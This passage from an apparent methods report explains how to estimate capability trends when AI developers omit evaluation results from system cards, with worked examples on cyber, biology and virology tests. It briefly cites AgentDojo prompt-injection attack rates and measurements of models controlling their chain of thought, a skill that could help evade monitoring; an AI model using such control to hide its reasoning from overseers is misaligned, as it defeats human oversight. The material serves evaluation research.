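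A dropped evaluation can also hide a low score. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released, and noted that Mythos 5.1's capabilities power Claude Security, a product for its enterprise customers. A high cyber score signals risk to regulators, but it also helps sell the product to security teams. A developer that cares more about sales will publish high scores and omit low ones.

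Developers' claims can also be narrower than they sound. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic says the model meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on all the cyber evaluations reported there. That comparison doesn't cover any test the card leaves out.

### Models that include the omission

A forecaster can build these possibilities into the statistics. The economist James Heckman published a well-known method in 1979, called a selection model, which uses one equation for the score and another for whether the score appears. For a series of models, the equations could be

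score = a + b × t + ε

reported if g₀ + g₁x + g₂w + u > 0

Here x is the visible facts about the model, such as its date and its other scores, and w is something that affects reporting but not the score. The terms ε and u contain everything else, and ρ is the correlation between them. Unexpectedly good scores are more likely to be reported if ρ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Let v = g₀ + g₁x + g₂w, and let σ be the standard deviation of ε. The probability of reporting is Φ(v), and the average reported score is

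a + b × t + ρσλ(v), where λ(v) = φ(v)/Φ(v)

Suppose σ is 10 points, ρ is −0.5 and a developer reports half of its scores, so v = 0 and λ(v) is about 0.80. Reported scores then average 4 points below the trend line, and missing scores 4 points above it. In the earlier example of a developer that publishes only scores below a fixed threshold, ρ is at its extreme of −1.

An analyst applies the correction in two steps, first estimating v from the pattern of reported and missing results, then adding λ(v) to the trend regression as an extra variable. Six models provide far too little data for this, so the analyst would need to pool scores from many models and tests.

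A pattern-mixture model leaves the reasons for reporting aside and asks how different the missing scores are. The analyst predicts a missing score from the reported ones and then shifts the prediction by an amount δ:

average missing score = prediction from reported scores + δ

The analyst can't estimate δ from the data, so they try several values and check whether the conclusion changes. Medical statisticians do the same when patients may have dropped out of a trial because the treatment wasn't working.

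In the invented series of six models, suppose the developer publishes the true scores of A to E and omits F. A line fitted to the first five scores rises by 12.1 points per half-year and predicts 70% for F. Adding F at 70% leaves the slope at 12.1, while adding it at 80% raises the slope to 13.5 and adding it at 60% lowers it to 10.7.

Readers can also run the calculation backwards, from a claim to the score that would overturn it. If a forecaster claims that progress is at least 10 points per half-year, F would have to score below about 55% to overturn the claim, which is 15 points below the prediction and worse than E. Judging whether such a drop is plausible is easier than estimating ρ.

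Refused questions offer a rare chance to measure δ, because another version of the same model may answer them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as Astra but refuses less often. On the 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind refused 9.4%.

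| | Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with refusals counted as failures | 63.3% (38 questions) | 78.3% (47 questions) |
| Score with refusals counted as successes | 90.0% (54 questions) | 85.0% (51 questions) |
| Refusals implied by the two scores | 16 | 4 |

If Rosalind answered 12 questions that Astra had refused, and its other results stayed the same, then it got 9 of those 12 right. That is 75%, compared with Astra's 86% on the questions it answered, so δ is about −11 points. With only 12 questions, the margin of error is around 25 points either way, so the refused questions may not be harder. If Astra had got 75% of all its refused questions right, it would have 50 correct answers, or 83%, slightly above the 80% threshold. Rosalind needs only one correct answer among its four refusals to reach that threshold, so OpenAI's original decision to treat Astra as above the threshold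 looks sound.

A shared-parameter model is useful when the same underlying ability affects both the score and the omission. If θ is latent capability, one test could have the equations

score = α + βθ + e

probability of omission = Φ(g + hθ)

h is positive for a test that developers drop when models become too strong, and negative for a costly trial that they reserve for the strongest models. In both cases, the omission is evidence about θ, along with the model's scores on other tests. Suppose those scores make it equally likely that a new model matches its predecessor or is much stronger. If developers would drop a test for 20% of models at the lower level and 60% at the higher one, its absence raises the probability of the stronger model from 50% to 75%.

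This approach assumes that once θ is known, the missing score has no further effect on whether it is reported. The assumption is plausible when a developer decides which tests to run before testing begins, but it fails when the developer runs a test, gets an embarrassing score and leaves it out. A selection model allows for that but needs other strong assumptions. No one seems to have published an application of any of these models to system cards, so they are all proposals here.

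### What Heckman's correction needs

Without a variable such as w, the same visible facts would determine both the trend and λ(v), and λ(v) is almost a straight line over much of its range. For v between −1 and 1, a straight line accounts for about 99% of the variation in λ(v). It is then hard to tell from the regression whether scores rose because models improved or because developers reported different ones. Only the slight curve in λ(v) separates the two explanations, and its shape comes from the assumption that the errors are normally distributed.

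An analyst can use a variable w that affects whether a score is reported, but not the score itself, to compare models that look alike except in how likely their scores were to be reported. If reported scores are higher among models whose scores were less likely to be reported, that is evidence that developers favour unexpectedly good results when choosing what to report.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested how much this matters using simulated data with a known true curve. He hid about half of the outcomes using a rule strongly correlated with their random part (ρ = 0.9), then checked whether each method's 90% prediction intervals contained new outcomes in the regions where most data were missing.

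| Method | Variable that affects only reporting | Intervals containing the outcome | Bias in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Present but unused | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Reweighting with the true reporting probabilities | Present | 43.1% | 0.678 |
| Heckman, two steps | Present | 88.9% | 0.002 |
| Heckman, two steps | Absent | 40.3% | 0.778 |
| Heckman, joint likelihood | Absent | 84.7% | 0.582 |

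The largest of these biases are serious relative to the random part of each outcome, which had a standard deviation of 0.5. Reweighting, which gives more influence to the kinds of results that rarely appear, did worse than no correction because the few such results that were reported were also the least typical. The intervals in the last row contained most outcomes because they were very wide, even though the predictions were biased.

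Howe then studied real reporting decisions in an archive of Papers with Code, a site that collected published benchmark results until it closed in 2025. Researchers introducing a new AI method usually test it on some of the standard datasets and skip others. For each type of task, Howe took the eight datasets with the most reported results and fitted Heckman's model, using a method's results on other datasets as a measure of its ability. He had no variable that affected whether a result was reported without also affecting the result itself.

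In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimate of ρ hit its limit of 1 or −1, a typical sign that the data can't determine it. The remaining estimates differed even in sign. For one pair of image-recognition tests, ρ was 0.87, which suggests that researchers reported unexpectedly good results. For machine translation it was −0.90, which suggests the opposite. Howe, whose paper is a single-author preprint, presents these fits as a caution, not as an estimate of bias. Fitting the same model to system cards would probably work no better, since there are fewer cards and their tests change more often.

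Release deadlines might explain why some results are missing, because a short testing period leaves less time to produce them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the evaluators received access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. They received updated versions on 6 November and submitted their final report on 13 November, four days before the release. A test that needed a month of laboratory work could not have fitted into this schedule.

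But for this to work, a deadline must affect only whether the result appears, which is doubtful. A company may hurry to release an impressive model, or give a worrying one more time for safety work. Rushed testers may also do less elicitation, which lowers the score directly. Delays with outside causes, such as illness at an evaluator or a shortage of graders, would be more convincing, but an analyst could use them only if system cards recorded them consistently.

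Howe suggests page limits and dataset release dates as other candidates. Page limits can explain why a conference paper leaves out a result, but not why a system card of more than 190 pages does. Release dates are more useful, since a card can't report a test that didn't yet exist. But a test that has been public for a while may enter a model's training data and raise its score. Release dates therefore work best for private tests, provided that their creators didn't time them around a particular model.

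### A sensitivity analysis based on stated reasons

As long as there are no good candidates for w, a pattern-mixture model is the most practical choice. The reasons developers give for dropping or skipping an evaluation can guide the choice of δ. The table uses the earlier series, in which A to E have exact scores and F is missing. Its ranges are judgements informed by the cases above.

| Reason given for omitting F | Range assumed for F | Slope per half-year |
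|---|---|---|
| The test is saturated | 90% to 100% | 15.0 to 16.4 |
| F is no more capable than E | 50% to 65% | 9.3 to 11.4 |
| The test is flawed | 60% to 80% | 10.7 to 13.5 |
| Testers ran out of time | 60% to 80% | 10.7 to 13.5 |
| Publishing would create a security risk | 70% to 90% | 12.1 to 15.0 |
| Competition, or no reason | 50% to 100% | 9.3 to 16.4 |

The claim that progress is at least 10 points per half-year holds in four of the six rows. It is in doubt if the developer considers F no more capable than E, or if the developer's reasons give no information about F's ability. When the developer considers F no more capable, the range for F still extends slightly above E's score of 60%, because Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on automated tests despite a similar judgement.

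A full analysis would draw many values for F's score from the chosen range, add random scatter, refit the line each time and combine the results, so that the margin of error includes the uncertainty about F. It should also allow for the chance that the stated reason is wrong or incomplete. In this series, a claim that the test is saturated would be surprising, because E scored only 60%. Unless the developer could point to an internal model with a much higher score, it would be safer to start the range at 60%, which widens the range of possible slopes to between 10.7 and 16.4. The explanation for GPT-6 Luna's missing biology tests deserves more trust, because OpenAI published the lower scores that the explanation relied on.

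It also helps to know whether a test mattered to the developer's decision. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess thresholds from "additional informational assessments". If a threshold evaluation disappears from the next card, the analyst has more reason to ask for an explanation and to try a wide range of δ.

When several results are missing for the same reason, the analyst should usually shift their imputed scores together, because an assumption that is wrong for one is probably wrong for the others. If D and F both scored 10 points above their imputed values, the slope rises by 1.7 points, but if D scored 10 points below and F 10 points above, it rises by only 1.1. If A and F were the missing models and both scored 10 points above their imputed values, the errors would cancel and the slope wouldn't change.

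## What can be concluded without assuming why results are missing?

In the last table, F's score could be anything from 50% to 100% when the developer gave no reason for omitting it. An analyst can treat every gap in a series this way, by considering every value consistent with the system cards and reporting the full range of results. Economists call this partial identification. A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow the range of logically possible values but don't determine a single one.

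The economist Charles Manski has developed the approach since 1989, starting from simple arithmetic. Let Y be a model's score and c a threshold, and let R be 1 if readers can tell which side of the threshold the score is on. The share of models above the threshold must satisfy

P(Y > c | R = 1) × P(R = 1) ≤ P(Y > c) ≤ P(Y > c | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(R = 0)

because the unseen scores could all be below the threshold or all above it. In the six-model series with a threshold of 50%, two models are above, three are below and D is unknown. The share above is therefore between 2/6 and 3/6. The width of this range is the share of models without a result, and it doesn't shrink if the developer releases more models and reports them in the same way.

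OpenAI's raw and refusal-adjusted scores are bounds of the same kind, and the distance between them is the share of questions the model refused.

Joel Horowitz and Manski extended the approach to randomised trials in which patients' outcomes, background characteristics or both are missing. System cards have a similar problem with missing characteristics, because estimating a trend requires dates as well as scores, and outsiders often don't know when a model first existed.

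The usual alternative is to assume that results are missing at random. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. He proposes a "Law of Decreasing Credibility": conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes the resulting procedure, in which the analyst first finds the range that the data alone allow, then adds assumptions and reports what each one changes. Readers can then stop at the last assumption they accept. The earlier sensitivity analysis with δ instead started from a single prediction and relaxed it.

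### Bounds on the slope

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the scores, so its bounds are easy to find when each score lies in a known interval. For the highest slope, take the top of the interval for each model with a positive weight and the bottom for each model with a negative weight. For the lowest slope, do the reverse. If w is a model's weight and its score lies between l and u, then

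highest slope = Σ w × u (where w > 0) + Σ w × l (where w < 0)

In the six-model series, A, B and E have exact scores of 12%, 20% and 60%. Inserting these leaves

slope = (30 − 0.5C + 0.5D + 2.5F)/17.5

where C, D and F stand for the unseen scores.

| Model | Possible scores | Value for the lowest slope | Value for the highest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0% to 50% | 50% | 0% |
| D | 0% to 100% | 0% | 100% |
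| F | 50% to 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Slope per half-year | | 7.4 | 18.9 |

Progress was therefore between 7.4 and 18.9 points per half-year. This range is wide mostly because F's interval is wide. The range includes the true slope of 12.5, the results of all three shortcuts, and the slope of 15.7 that would follow if F had scored 95%.

Other fields routinely fit lines to data recorded as intervals. *Inference for best linear approximations to set identified functions* (2012) gives the example of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which collects wage data in brackets from employers and uses them to produce estimates for 801 occupations. Nobody seems to have published worst-case bounds on a trend in system-card scores, so applying the method here is a proposal.

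### If scores never fall

The bounds become much narrower if no model scores below its predecessor. C must then lie between 20% and 50%, D between 20% and 60%, and F between 60% and 100%. The slope is between 10.3 and 17.1, and it is lowest when C and D are equal. Applying the rule to the intervals alone would give a lower bound of 9.4, which is too low because it uses 50% for C and 20% for D, and D can't be below C.

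Molinari calls the exact range sharp, and a range that also includes some impossible values an outer region. Finding the sharp range by hand gets harder as the series grows, because each assumption links the scores of several models. A computer can find it by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to constraints. *Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments* (2018) uses this method for regressions on interval data.

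Economists often assume this kind of monotonicity, for example that more schooling never lowers a person's wage. *Monotone Response for Random Objects* (2026) extends such assumptions to outcomes that are intervals.

The assumption helps here because three scores are exact. If the cards reported only that each model did at least as well as the last, the slope could be anything from 0 to 25.7. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) finds a similar result when estimating the share of cases with a hidden property from language models' yes-or-no answers. Weak assumptions about ordering allowed any share from 0% to 100%, and only outside calibration narrowed that range.

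If we assume that scores never fall over time, the earlier claim that progress is at least 10 points every six months holds whatever the missing scores are. But scores do sometimes fall, as OpenAI's September system card for Astra and its related models shows.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Later model (September) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | GPT-6 Sol: 66.3% | −12.8 |
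| ExploitGym | 30.3% | GPT-6 Sol: 22.1% | −8.2 |
| Hard-negative protein binding | 7.6% | Astra: 0.0% | −7.6 |
| WCB, a SecureBio biology test | 67.6% | Astra: 61.6% | −6.0 |
| DNA sequence design | 13.7% | Astra: 11.27% | −2.4 |

OpenAI had released a stronger model, Astra, 19 days before GPT-6 Sol. Astra scored 85.4% on SEC-Bench Pro, so a series that lists every release in order would fall by 19 points at GPT-6 Sol, even though OpenAI's best model was as capable as before.

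The comparison also depends on how many tokens (units of text) the models use. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its higher maximum scores by using more tokens. At similar token counts, GPT-6 Sol did about as well on SEC-Bench Pro and better on ExploitGym. The no-falls assumption is therefore more plausible for scores at a fixed token budget than for maximum scores.

Astra's declines are harder to explain away because it was the new flagship. Some may be due to chance or to flaws in the tests, as with the protein-binding task. But the bounds apply to measured scores, which can fall for these reasons too.

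### Weaker assumptions

If scores can fall by up to 8 points from one model to the next, a limit that covers all of Astra's declines in the table, the slope lies between 8.9 and 17.6 points per half-year. The claim that it is at least 10 is unsettled again, because it depends on whether falls of this size are possible.

Alternatively, the analyst can track the developer's best score so far. This record can't fall, even if a smaller model released after a flagship scores lower. In the six-model series, the slope of the record lies between 10.3 and 21.7. The lower bound is the same as under the no-falls assumption but needs no assumption about individual models. The upper bound is higher because D might have scored 100%, and the record would then have stayed there for E and F. The record describes the developer's best model at each date, which is a slightly different quantity, and it includes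 the lucky scores discussed earlier.

Assuming a cap on the rise between releases can lower the upper bound. If no model falls below its predecessor or rises more than 25 points above it, F can score at most 85% and the slope lies between 10.3 and 14.6. But OpenAI's September card makes a 25-point cap look doubtful. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, whose cards are eight weeks apart, scores rose by about 41 points on Sandbox Bench, 32 on CyScenarioBench, 31 on SRE-Bench, 23 on FrontierCyber and 12 on ExploitGym. A 41-point cap would not lower the bound below what the no-falls assumption already gives, because even a score of 100% for F would be 40 points above E's 60%.

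These were cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI's scores on its advanced biology tests changed much less. A cap based on the history of the same kind of test would be more credible than a single cap for every domain.

| Assumption | Slope per half-year |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 to 18.9 |
| No fall of more than 8 points | 8.9 to 17.6 |
| No falls | 10.3 to 17.1 |
| No falls and no rise of more than 25 points | 10.3 to 14.6 |
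| None, but for the best score so far | 10.3 to 21.7 |

Published scores can sometimes refute an assumption. B and E are three releases and 40 points apart, so the score must have jumped by at least 13.3 points between two consecutive releases. This rules out any lower cap on the change per release, but the scores can't show that a higher cap is true.

Forecasters often assume, without saying so, that the trend is a straight line. *Confidence Intervals for Projections of Partially Identified Parameters* (2016) treats this assumption separately from finding the straight line that best fits a trend of any shape. The bounds above are for the best-fitting line, so they don't require the trend to be straight. If the trend is straight and every score is within 5 points of it, the slope must be between 10.0 and 14.5. This range is much narrower than the bounds above, but the 5-point limit has to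 come from outside the cards.

Two statements about the same score can also narrow its range, since the score must satisfy both. In Manski's example, three clinicians' records put patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the true chance is the same for all three, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The two wider ranges set these limits, and the narrowest adds nothing. For a model, the statements might come from its system card and its launch announcement. If their ranges don't overlap, they probably describe different versions of the model or different test conditions.

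Knowing why results are missing can also help narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) narrows bounds on the prevalence of HIV in Malawi by distinguishing between types of missing data. Similarly, an analyst of system cards could use a narrower interval for a test that the developer dropped as saturated than for one it never mentioned.

### Bounds on the crossing date

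The cards give much more information about which released model first crossed the 50% threshold than about the slope. A, B and C, the only models before D, are all below the threshold and E is above it, so the first to cross was either D or E. This is true whether or not scores ever fell from one model to the next. D and E were released half a year apart.

The date when the fitted line reaches 50% is far less certain. If the average of the six scores is ȳ and the slope is b, the line crosses at

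t = 2.5 + (50 − ȳ)/b

Both ȳ and b depend on the missing scores, so the analyst has to vary them together. Across all combinations of the highest and lowest possible scores for C, D and F, the crossing lies between t = 2.1 and t = 5.5, a range of about 20 months. If scores never fall, the crossing lies between t = 2.5 and t = 4.25.

A forecaster who needs the date of the first crossing should therefore use the sequence of verdicts, not the line. For OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, the verdicts were "below" in July and "met" in November. Astra's card adds a "below" on 3 September. If all three verdicts are right, OpenAI's flagship models crossed the threshold in the 11 weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra's release on 17 November, though an unreleased model may have crossed it earlier.

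### Missing results and sampling error

The bounds so far describe the developer's measured scores. A forecaster may care more about the models' true success rates, which the scores estimate with sampling error. If each exact score comes from 100 questions and the verdicts describe true success rates, sampling error in the scores of A, B and E gives each end of the range from 7.4 to 18.9 a standard error of about 0.7 points.

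Using 10,000 questions instead of 100 would reduce this error to 0.07 points, but the range would still be 11.4 points wide. A larger sample reduces sampling error but can't fill in results the developer never reported, a distinction Manski regards as central.

Extending the range by 1.64 standard errors at each end, which gives 6.3 to 20.0, accounts for sampling error as well. Guido Imbens and Manski showed in 2004 that this is enough for the interval to contain the true slope 95% of the time, provided the range is wide compared with the standard error. In that case, a true slope near one end of the range has almost no chance of falling outside the other end of the interval. Extending the range by 1.96 standard errors, to 6.0 to 20.3, would be necessary only if the interval had to contain the whole range of possible slopes, because it could then fail at either end.

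The right multiplier depends on the width of the range, W, and the standard error, s. Imbens and Manski choose the value k that satisfies

Φ(k + W/s) − Φ(−k) = 0.95

If the range is three or more standard errors wide, k is about 1.64, and if it is one standard error wide, k is 1.68. If the developer publishes every score, W = 0 and k is the usual 1.96. A forecaster who used 1.64 in that case would have only 90% confidence.

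These intervals don't cover error from differences in testing conditions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a study of how to predict missing benchmark scores, notes that different testing software can change a score by more than 5 points. If A, B and E could each be wrong by 5 points in either direction, the worst-case range for the slope would widen to between 5.9 and 20.4.

Sampling error is sometimes the larger problem. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it. Only three of the gaps were statistically convincing, even before allowing for hidden versions of the models. One of those three would no longer be convincing if the developer had privately tested three or more versions.

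### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Worst-case bounds have long been criticised as too wide. In a 1954 review of the Kinsey report on male sexual behaviour, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested allowing for the worst case when people don't answer a survey. Cochran later dismissed the resulting error estimates as too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes a similar complaint about worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment, which often include zero and so leave open whether the treatment helps or harms.

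The bounds on the six-model series show that the models improved by at least 7.4 points per half-year, but not whether they improved by more than 12. A forecaster who needs to know that can make an assumption that settles it, but should then say that the answer depends on the assumption.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* finds that a large table of models' benchmark scores is "effectively rank-2", meaning that two underlying numbers per model account for most of the pattern in the scores. An analyst who assumes that D follows the same pattern as other models could use its other results to predict its missing score within a narrow range. But the developer may have withheld the score because D didn't follow that pattern.

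Whether a wide range matters depends on the decision. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) considers evidence sufficient if every situation consistent with it calls for the same action. Suppose a company will expand its safety team if progress exceeds 5 points per half-year. The bounds are more than 11 points apart, but they are enough to decide because both are above 5. They would not be enough if the cut-off were 12, because F could have scored 55% or 95%, and those scores would lead to different decisions.

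A decision-maker still doesn't have to pick one slope. Suppose preparing safeguards early means a loss of 3 units, while being unprepared means a loss of 10 if progress is fast and none if it is slow. Under the maximin rule, the decision-maker chooses the option with the better worst case. Here that is preparing, because its worst loss is 3, compared with 10 for being unprepared.

The minimax-regret rule compares each option with the best choice in hindsight. Preparing unnecessarily loses 3 units, and waiting when progress is fast loses 7 more than preparing would have, so this rule also favours preparing. If the loss from being unprepared were only 5, the regret from waiting would fall to 2, and minimax regret would favour waiting while maximin would still favour preparing. Neither rule requires a probability for fast progress, but both require estimates of the losses, which may be just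 as contentious.

### Bounds in recent AI evaluation research

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, apply partial identification to uncertainty about how to score a test. They tried to reconstruct past claims about the results of 124 evaluations from Inspect Evals, a public collection that the UK's AI Security Institute helped create. The necessary evidence was missing for 110 of the evaluations.

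Where the evidence was available, Qin and Tong calculated the results under every scoring rule they considered reasonable or worth checking. On AgentDojo, which measures how often attackers can mislead a model with hidden instructions, attacks on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 20.8% of the time under the published rule, compared with 27.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Under another rule, the rates were 32.0% and 19.7%, reversing their order. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under all five rules, so the evidence was enough to identify the model with the lowest rate but not to rank them all. Forecasters could report system-card trends in the same way, separating the claims that hold for all possible values of the missing scores from those that don't.

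Unfinished evaluations raise a similar problem. *ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) replayed completed comparisons between AI agents as if testing had stopped early. On three benchmarks, 15% to 25% of the tasks were enough to reach the same decisions as the full results, within preset limits on errors and undecided cases. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and the smaller SWE-bench Lite still had too many undecided comparisons at 95%.

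Worst-case bounds would never allow a decision after 25% of the tasks. Even if one agent had solved all of them and the other none, the second agent could solve all of the remaining 75% and the first none, leaving the first 50 points behind. Huang and Shen therefore rely on the completed tasks being representative of the rest when they decide early. They make this more plausible by requiring results from every group of tasks, such as every software project in a coding benchmark. They can also check it because the full results exist, which isn't possible for a score that a developer keeps private.

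*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) starts from worst-case bounds on an average and uses AI-generated measurements as extra evidence about the missing values. It treats these measurements as a form of shadow variable. A shadow variable is related to the missing score but, once that score is known, is unrelated to whether the score is reported. A shadow variable is roughly the reverse of the variable w in Heckman's method, which affects reporting but not the score.

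A public benchmark score could serve as a shadow variable if a developer's decision to publish a dangerous capability result depended only on that result. But developers also use other scores to decide which tests to run. OpenAI skipped GPT-6 Luna's advanced biology tests because of its scores on the easier ones, so the scores on those easier tests would not qualify as a shadow variable.

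## Can outside evaluations fill in what a developer left out?

Because the developer published nothing about model D, the worst-case bounds on its score are 0% and 100%. If an independent laboratory has run a similar test on D, its result makes most of the values in between implausible. The plausible range narrows more when the laboratory's scores usually track the developer's closely, and when both tested the same version of the model under similar conditions.

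### Who tests frontier models, and on what terms

Six organisations publish outside results that a forecaster might use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies. The others are SecureBio, METR, the security company Irregular, and Epoch AI, which collects benchmark results.

Outside evaluators' results reach the public in several ways. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on its own website, while Anthropic printed AISI's findings on Opus 5 in its system card. CAISI and AISI worked together on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a Chinese open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is its own account of tests that also appear in OpenAI's card.

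| Evaluator | What it measures | Version tested | Where results appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks; how easily others can monitor a model's reasoning | An early snapshot of Opus 5; two Astra models with cyber safeguards off | Its website and developers' cards |
| CAISI | Cyber capabilities | Kimi K3 | A US government website |
| METR | Length of tasks a model can complete; speed of AI research inside companies | An early version of Mythos Preview, among others | Its own reports, one with redactions by Anthropic |
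| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and longer biology tasks | Pre-release and helpful-only versions of Astra, with classifiers off | OpenAI's card and its own reports |
| Irregular | Finding and exploiting software flaws; multi-stage attacks | Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Its website and OpenAI's card |
| Epoch AI | Mostly general benchmarks | Mostly released models | A public database |

It is harder to find out what a developer could have changed or held back. Anthropic let AISI test Opus 5 at its own discretion and says it reproduced the findings verbatim, but Anthropic still decided whether to print them. OpenAI summarises SecureBio's results on Astra in its own words. Irregular says it worked with OpenAI but doesn't say whether OpenAI could review the article before publication.

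Even when the developer has no veto, an evaluator that needs early access to the next model has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. This matters less for open-weight models, because anyone can test them once the weights are public.

### Predicting a missing score

Multiple imputation is a standard way to use one set of scores to fill gaps in another. Donald Rubin developed it for surveys with unanswered questions. Nobody seems to have published an application of it to trends in system cards, so the procedure below is a proposal.

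Suppose an outside laboratory has tested all six models in the invented series, along with five of the developer's smaller models. The analyst begins with the models that have both an outside score and an exact in-house score. There are eight of these: A, B, E and the five smaller ones. Suppose a line fitted to the eight pairs gives

in-house score = 4 + 0.9 × outside score

with a typical error of 5 points. The analyst can now predict the scores that the developer didn't publish.

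| Model | In the system card | Outside score | Predicted in-house score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Below 50% | 32% | 32.8% |
| D | Nothing | 50% | 49.0% |
| F | Above 50% | 75% | 71.5% |

Next, the analyst draws several plausible values for each missing score by adding random error to the prediction. This error has to cover the scatter around the line and the uncertainty about the line itself, since eight pairs don't determine the 4 and the 0.9 exactly. Together these come to about 6 points. The analyst discards any draw that puts C above 50% or F below 50%, because it contradicts the system card.

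Each set of draws completes the series, and the analyst fits a trend to each completed series separately.

| Set | C | D | F | Slope per half-year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 43 | 74 | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 29 | 52 | 66 | 11.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 40 | 56 | 79 | 13.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 31 | 47 | 63 | 11.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 27 | 48 | 75 | 13.0 | 1.0 |

Rubin's rules combine the results. The final estimate is the average slope, which is 12.4. Its variance is

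W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where W is the average of the squared standard errors, B is the variance of the slopes across the sets, and m is the number of sets. Here W is 0.89, B is 0.85 and m is 5, so the variance is 1.91 and the standard error is 1.4. A real analysis would use at least 20 sets, which a computer can produce in seconds.

Inserting the three best guesses from the earlier table also gives a slope of 12.4, but with a standard error of only 0.5. As with the midpoints, the software treats guesses as measurements. The guesses also lie exactly on the fitted relation, so the series has less scatter than real scores would. The multiple draws restore the missing scatter, and the differences between the five slopes add the uncertainty about the missing values to the standard error.

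The correction matters less when models vary widely around the trend. With the 10-point scatter assumed in the earlier likelihood example, the standard error would be 2.4 with single guesses and 2.6 with multiple imputation.

Both versions give a much narrower range than the worst-case bounds of 7.4 to 18.9, because the analyst assumes that the relation between outside and in-house scores also holds for C, D and F. That assumption may be wrong. If the developer withheld D's score because it was surprisingly high, the prediction from the outside score will be too low. The analyst can test for this by adding a shift δ to the draws, as in the pattern-mixture model.

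### Too few models in common

System cards usually offer far fewer pairs of scores than the eight in the invented example. OpenAI and AISI both measured how well models can control their chain of thought (their written reasoning) when told to, a skill that could help a model evade monitoring. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instruction 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%. AISI's figures were 48% and 93%.

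AISI's scores are about 32 points higher than OpenAI's for both models, but two models are too few to show whether subtracting 32 reliably converts one series into the other. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so its error can't be estimated. The conversion also fails for low scores, since a model with 20% on AISI's test would get −12% on OpenAI's. OpenAI found that models have more trouble controlling longer reasoning, so the gap probably depends on the reasoning length OpenAI chose to report.

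*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) studies how well a few benchmark scores predict the rest, using what amounts to a linear regression. More flexible methods did not predict better. In a complete table of 5,452 models' scores on 57 MMLU subjects, two underlying dimensions explain 90% of the variation, so scores on a few subjects predict most of the others.

A table compiled from research papers and model cards was much less useful. It covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks but has only 33.8% of the possible scores, and Smola concludes that too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well. If the missing scores were spread at random, an average pair of benchmarks would have only nine or ten models in common. The problem is probably worse for dangerous capability evaluations, since many are private and developers replace them often.

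### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) looks like a good test for combining outside and in-house scores, because Anthropic, OpenAI and SecureBio have all used it. OpenAI describes it as 322 questions, some with images, about problems in virology experiments. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

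| Model | Tester | Score | Treatment of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 45% | Not stated |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 47% | Not stated |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 56% | Not stated |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 59% | Not stated; highest of several snapshots |
| Astra | OpenAI | 55.8% | Counted as failures |
| Astra | OpenAI | 63.1% | Counted as successes |
| Astra, pre-release | SecureBio | 57.8% | Excluded |

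The scores for Opus 5 and Astra are too close to rank the two models with confidence. Opus 5's 59% is slightly above SecureBio's 57.8% for Astra. But OpenAI's two figures imply that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions in OpenAI's run, and excluding these, as SecureBio does, would give Astra 60.2%, slightly above Opus 5. With 322 questions, each score has a standard error of almost 3 points, which is larger than either gap.

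The 60.2% and SecureBio's 57.8% come closest here to a repeated measurement, because they describe nearly the same model with refusals handled the same way. The 2.4-point difference could come from chance, the change of checkpoint or different test settings. The similarity between the two organisations' results is encouraging, but a single pair can't establish how much their results usually differ.

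Before putting all these scores into one series, an analyst would need to know:

- whether Anthropic used the same 322 questions and gave no partial credit. Both companies cite the same expert average, which suggests that it did;
- how many questions each Claude model refused, and how Anthropic scored them;
- how many snapshots Anthropic tested, and whether the highest score came from the helpful-only version;
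- which tools, reasoning settings and number of attempts each tester allowed;
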